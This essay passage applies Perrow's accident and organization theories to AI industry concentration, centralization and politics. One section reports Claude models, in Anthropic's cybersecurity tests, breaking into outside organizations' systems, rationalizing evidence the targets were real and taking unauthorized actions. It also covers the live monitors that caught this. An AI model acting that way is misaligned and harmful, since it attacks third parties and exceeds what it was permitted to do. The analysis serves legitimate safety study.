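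The only solution Perrow could see was to redesign the system and accept lower efficiency. Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but much less efficient. The United States had adopted a small reactor design from its nuclear navy, and power companies enlarged it to an unsafe size to save money.

Perrow's dilemma bears on a dispute about whether the most capable AI would be safer with a few developers or with many. He did not write about this dispute, and his dilemma concerns control within one system, so applying it to an industry is an inference. The argument for a few developers resembles his argument about tight coupling. If a dangerous flaw could spread in hours, three companies could agree to stop faster than thirty, and a regulator could watch them more closely. Having fewer rivals might also reduce the pressure to hurry, and Perrow thought that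 pressure multiplied the small failures that grow into large accidents.

The argument for having many AI developers resembles Perrow's argument about complexity. A hospital or bank using a model may notice strange behaviour that the developer never would, but it can switch to another model only if an independent one exists. If most firms that use AI depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them at once.

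The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of safety. Ten developers that use the same data centres and testing company may be more tightly coupled than three that share nothing. Perrow's remedy also works best for hazards that shrink when people divide them. Half a tank of chlorine poisons fewer people than a full one, but a dangerous AI model is no safer when ten companies each have a copy. He recommended abandoning systems that nobody could break into modules, such as existing nuclear plants. His work supports limits on the most dangerous AI systems at least as much as it supports either side of the argument about how many developers there should be.

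### How writers on AI use Perrow

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, set an early pattern by separating two subjects that Perrow had come to see as linked. It cites *Normal Accidents* in a chapter on organizational risks but discusses concentration of power under the heading of malicious use.

Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, co-written by Art Kleiner, brings the two ideas closer together. It places AI beside nuclear plants and space missions on Perrow's chart of risky systems, and argues that the greatest danger comes when complex, tightly coupled organizations use AI that is also complex and tightly coupled. Its main business example is Zillow, a property website that used an algorithm to buy homes. By November 2021, Zillow had bought 27,000 homes but sold only 17,000. It closed the division, wrote off $304 million and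 cut about 2,000 jobs.

Zillow is a weak example of a system accident. Its algorithm misjudged an unusual housing market, and the company lost money on the houses it had bought. The article also quotes the claim that a system is tightly coupled because nobody can see inside it. In Perrow's terms, opacity is part of complexity, while coupling depends on how much time and slack there is to respond. For example, an opaque model that only drafts letters for a person to check is loosely coupled.

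*When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* (Teachout, 2025) makes an argument close to that of *The Next Catastrophe*, though it does not mention Perrow. Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the market for cloud computing, on which AI depends. She warns that if any one of them collapsed, hospitals could close and businesses could be disrupted, and that the companies can use this dependence to influence policy. She makes a strong case about how far the damage would spread but says less about how likely a collapse is. A large provider may run its computers more reliably than a small hospital could run its own.

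Recent papers have focused on what happens inside AI developers. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. They argue that competition, earlier successes, poor internal communication and weak outside oversight push AI developers toward this. They add that operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small faults informally. They offer this as a complement to Perrow's explanation, but it leads to a different remedy. Independent safety teams and outside inspectors might catch gradual drift, whereas Perrow thought some accidents would happen no matter how much oversight there was.

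Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Perrow had criticized accident investigators on similar grounds, because they blame whatever conditions they find at the damaged plant without checking whether safe plants have them too.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) combines Perrow with Leveson's approach of finding dangerous states of a whole system and redesigning it to remove or control them. It criticizes developers for confusing safety with better performance, and for leaving responsibility to front-line engineers or customers. Perrow made a similar objection when investigators blamed reactor operators.

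### Were Anthropic's test incidents a system accident?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires an account of the interactions involved. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published enough about one set of accidents to attempt this. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident.

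Several failures combined. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, the instructions described the system as its designers had intended it, not as it was. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Some models then explained away strong evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic had never tested a model with such mixed signals in an exercise that had no permitted solution.

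The interaction was therefore unexpected, as Perrow's theory requires. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. That alone does not make them component failures, because a valve that closed would have prevented Three Mile Island too. A better reason to doubt that the incidents were normal accidents is that the tests, though complex, were not tightly coupled. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time for a person or a monitoring program to step in, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

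The incidents also fail Perrow's test of effort, since basic checks on the connection could have caught the fault. One model recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. Better isolation would have contained the models' recklessness but not corrected it. These were preventable accidents with some features of a system accident.

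Perrow distrusted investigations by organizations with an interest in the result. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong and judged that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing. It has also given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to conduct its own investigation.

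The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 records and missed the incident; a later one covered about 481 million. As with the Davis-Besse memo, the evidence had existed for months without reaching anyone who could act on it. The same outside company had built all four tests, so its mistakes could affect successive Claude models.

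## Applying the argument to AI developers and firms that use AI

Writers on AI who cite Perrow have mostly taken up his theory of accidents. *Power at a Distance* (Bartley, Soener and Gershenson 2019) instead revises his account of the society of organizations and adds AI to it. It argues that organizations no longer absorb people as Perrow described, but that economic power remains concentrated, a condition it calls "concentration without centralization". Organizations increasingly exercise power across their own boundaries, partly through measurements and software that look neutral. This resembles Perrow's unobtrusive control, except that the rules and machines he described mostly governed employees, while a bank's credit-scoring model also governs loan applicants.

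Other work covers similar ground without citing Perrow. Neff's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025) describes AI as a set of technologies for centralization and control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. The state of Perrow's field may partly explain his absence. Davis noted in 2014 that many organizational sociologists had moved to business schools, where they taught strategy and needed to publish work that could pass for strategy research. Perrow also died before the current generation of AI products appeared, so applying his 1991 argument to today's AI companies is mostly inference.

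### What happens when firms stop needing workers

Wage dependence gave employers power in Perrow's account, but employers also needed workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need protects people, and that AI could end that need.

In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers.

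Governments have likewise needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might be in the same position. Such revenue can endanger democracy but does not always end it. Norway has stayed democratic with a great deal of oil money, perhaps because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived.

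As in Perrow's history, nobody has to plan the change. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to rivals that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. Perrow would probably have added that a firm that replaces its staff creates an externality, because their families and the taxpayer bear much of the cost.

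Employers abandoned the company towns Perrow describes when labour was plentiful, which supports part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI made labour permanently plentiful, employers would have little reason to offer houses and schools again. The textile mills fit the argument less well. They needed workers but still cut pay, because any one worker was easy to replace. A general need for labour protects workers only if they can withhold it, by leaving or by striking together. Workers who already lack that power have less to lose from AI than the paper's argument suggests, though they could still lose their wages.

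If AI replaced most workers, it would also remove the basis of Perrow's account, since a company that runs on AI has few employees to control or retain. People without wages would depend on whoever owned the AI or distributed its profits, which in many countries would probably be the state.

Perrow wanted medical care and similar services to be rights of citizenship instead of benefits of having a job. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state gains economic leverage over its citizens when it supports them and no longer depends on their taxes. Perrow's proposal is still reasonable because voters can defend a legal right more easily than employees can defend a job benefit, but its safety depends on secure elections.

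The argument is hard to test in advance. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument, and falling wages could have other causes.

### Would AI move control to headquarters?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge and cannot easily pass it on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI removes this obstacle.

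Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so each party's effort depends partly on what it could fall back on after a quarrel. A manager who owns her ovens could keep baking on her own, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owns the equipment in both cafés, it can coordinate them, but the manager has nothing to fall back on.

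The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the equipment of both cafés together. The second, α, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the value of her extra effort when she works alone with its value when she works with headquarters.

The parties divide the earnings by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join the business. Under this rule, what a manager adds in partnership with headquarters counts for one-sixth, and what she produces alone counts for one-half. What she adds when all three cooperate is the same whoever owns the equipment, so it drops out. Her incentive is then proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. The first is larger when

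λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive under central ownership, so central ownership is more productive whenever this condition is met, and can sometimes be more productive even when it isn't.

The model represents Hayek's point as knowledge that only the manager can hold. The ovens are then worthless to headquarters without her, so local ownership is better. AI weakens her position by turning what she knows into data that headquarters can own. Software can learn local tastes from sales records, or a skilled worker's methods from transcripts.

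A second obstacle is attention. Suppose a chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them. If the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α again at 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 2.4 if headquarters can follow 50 cafés, but by only 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI increases the number headquarters can follow, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

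Companies used information technology to centralize control long before current AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. These cases don't show how much information technology contributed to this shift, because big retailers could also grow by buying in bulk or taking over rivals.

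The end of inside contracting suggests that the model leaves out owners' desire for control. In the model, the parties jointly choose the form of ownership that produces the most. Winchester's management kept its own foremen for the sake of control even though costs rose. If owners today think the same way, they may use AI to centralize even where local managers would do better. A contractor's bargaining power came from knowing how to make the part faster. An employer that records every step of the work can learn the method at once, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to invest less in their skills as their bargaining power falls.

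### The limits of automating bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will give leaders so much control. They quote a 2025 essay by Dean Ball, written shortly before he joined the White House and became the main drafter of its AI plan. Ball noted that an executive's orders lose something at every level of management, and he expected thousands or even millions of AI agents to carry them out in unison.

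Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials in a bureaucracy pass orders down, but they also have to balance aims that have no common measure. In the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A computer can find the best way to reach a stated goal, but somebody has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Departments make many of these trade-offs low in the organization, as they adjust to one another.

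Subordinates can also mislead a central AI system. Chinese officials have long manipulated the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If those superiors rely on AI summaries, local officials can shape the documents the AI summarizes. Farrell and Shalizi add that models trained to do well on average handle unusual cases badly and may not flag them as unusual.

The argument about conflicting aims is the strongest of these, because a more capable model would not remove the conflict. The argument about unusual cases may not last, because it depends on how capable the models are, and they have improved quickly. Neither argument shows that power will stay dispersed. A chief executive could settle every trade-off personally and have AI agents apply the decisions, perhaps badly. The owners Perrow describes accepted higher costs in exchange for control, and they might have accepted worse decisions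 too.

Farrell and Shalizi also describe a use of AI that fits Perrow's control of premises, in which a language model can explain how an organization's general aims apply to a case its leaders never considered. For example, a senior Pentagon official wants staff to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Perrow's professionals learned most of their assumptions at university, but an AI adviser could supply assumptions while people work, and its owner could change them without retraining staff. The control would be imperfect, because a model may give different answers when the same question is worded differently.

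### Are AI-using firms satellites?

Many of Perrow's satellites depended on a big customer, whereas a firm that uses AI may depend on a big supplier. The harder it is to switch suppliers, the more dependent the firm is. A law firm that uses a model to draft letters can probably change developers in an afternoon. But an insurer that has built its claims department around one developer's agents would have to rebuild and retest the system, and the developer could raise its prices in the meantime.

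The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the public cannot hold the AI industry accountable without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. That power could persist even if customers changed models freely. According to Neff, two American companies control 55 percent of the world's cloud computing capacity. Amazon began as a bookshop and then rented computing to other businesses, so it could profit from their growth as well as its own. A firm that uses AI might switch developers, but both developers' models might run on the same company's computers. In Perrow's terms, the firm would still be a satellite of the cloud provider, even with several suppliers of models.

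Cheap models are the best reason to think firms that use AI can stay independent. The most advanced models are extremely expensive to train, so few companies can make them. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralized economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones than if the large ones keep a decisive edge. With capable small models, a firm could choose among more suppliers or run a model on its own computers.

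Cheap AI models could even help the network of small firms that Perrow wanted. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could favor decentralization if headquarters' knowledge also becomes easy to transfer. An independent café could then get forecasting and purchasing advice that once only a chain could afford. They still expect centralization to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

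However, cheaper AI does not guarantee more suppliers, because the same few developers may sell the cheap models. Lower prices also matter most to firms whose needs stay the same. A bank that uses AI to read loan applications can stop upgrading once a model is accurate enough, but a software company whose rivals use the newest models may have to keep buying from whichever developer has the best one. Dependence on AI developers is therefore likely to vary widely between industries, and the firms under the most competitive pressure may have the least choice.

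### Absorption without employment

Perrow's large organizations gained influence over people mainly by employing them. AI developers can serve enormous numbers of people with comparatively few staff, so if they absorb society, they would have to do it in another way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew much more in sales than in headcount. They also mention a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. In an early trial of a similar idea, Anthropic let a model make the key decisions for a small shop, which did not make a profit.

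Absorption does not require a job, though, and AI developers already supply some of what Perrow's large employers offered. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who treat AI models as close friends or romantic partners, and they expect AI to offer mentoring, therapy and teaching on a scale that people cannot match. Unlike a large employer, an AI developer can offer such things to anyone with a phone, not only to its staff.

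Absorption through AI looks weaker than absorption through work. An employee who quits may lose an income, health insurance and daily contact with friends, while someone who cancels a chatbot subscription loses only the chatbot. Absorption through AI could strengthen if opting out became harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this possibility to the legal system, where people already need a lawyer to get anything done. If schools, clinics and public offices came to assume that everyone had an AI assistant, it would mainly be people who could afford human help who could refuse one.

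A small staff also removes a check on the company's owners. Railroad and steel workers could stop production by striking. An AI developer's few thousand employees may be hard to replace today, which gives them some influence, but its users have no comparable way to act together.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the 2026 elections

The railroads in *Organizing America* used their wealth to win favours from legislators. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect concentrated firms to gain influence through lobbying too. AI developers also have a means of influence that the railroads lacked, because their systems search, summarize and select the information that voters see.

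Anthropic's structure separates wealth from control. A trust elects the majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Perrow expected wealth and power to spread or concentrate together, but much of this wealth could spread while a handful of trustees still choose most of the directors.

AI infrastructure resembles the railroads more closely. Neff describes an industry that seeks public investment in infrastructure to serve private interests, while the data centres, power supplies and undersea cables it relies on stay mostly out of public view. Building so much infrastructure gives chip makers, power companies and construction firms a reason to support AI developers politically, but it also makes the developers dependent on them.

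The US government has shown it can act against a leading AI developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Perrow blamed a weak American state for the freedom of the railroads, and today's state is plainly stronger. But the designation moved power from a company to the military without spreading it more widely. It also weakened a private limit on surveillance, which should worry anyone who shares the fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* of governments that no longer need their citizens' cooperation.

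In the November 2026 midterm elections, people in the AI industry also funded campaign groups that favoured light regulation, while supporters of stricter safety rules raised money for their own groups. The elections may not settle how AI is regulated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens, and the railroads Perrow studied got their subsidies from legislators already in office. The laws the new Congress passes will therefore be a better measure of the industry's influence than its campaign spending, though any AI bill would still need President Trump's signature.
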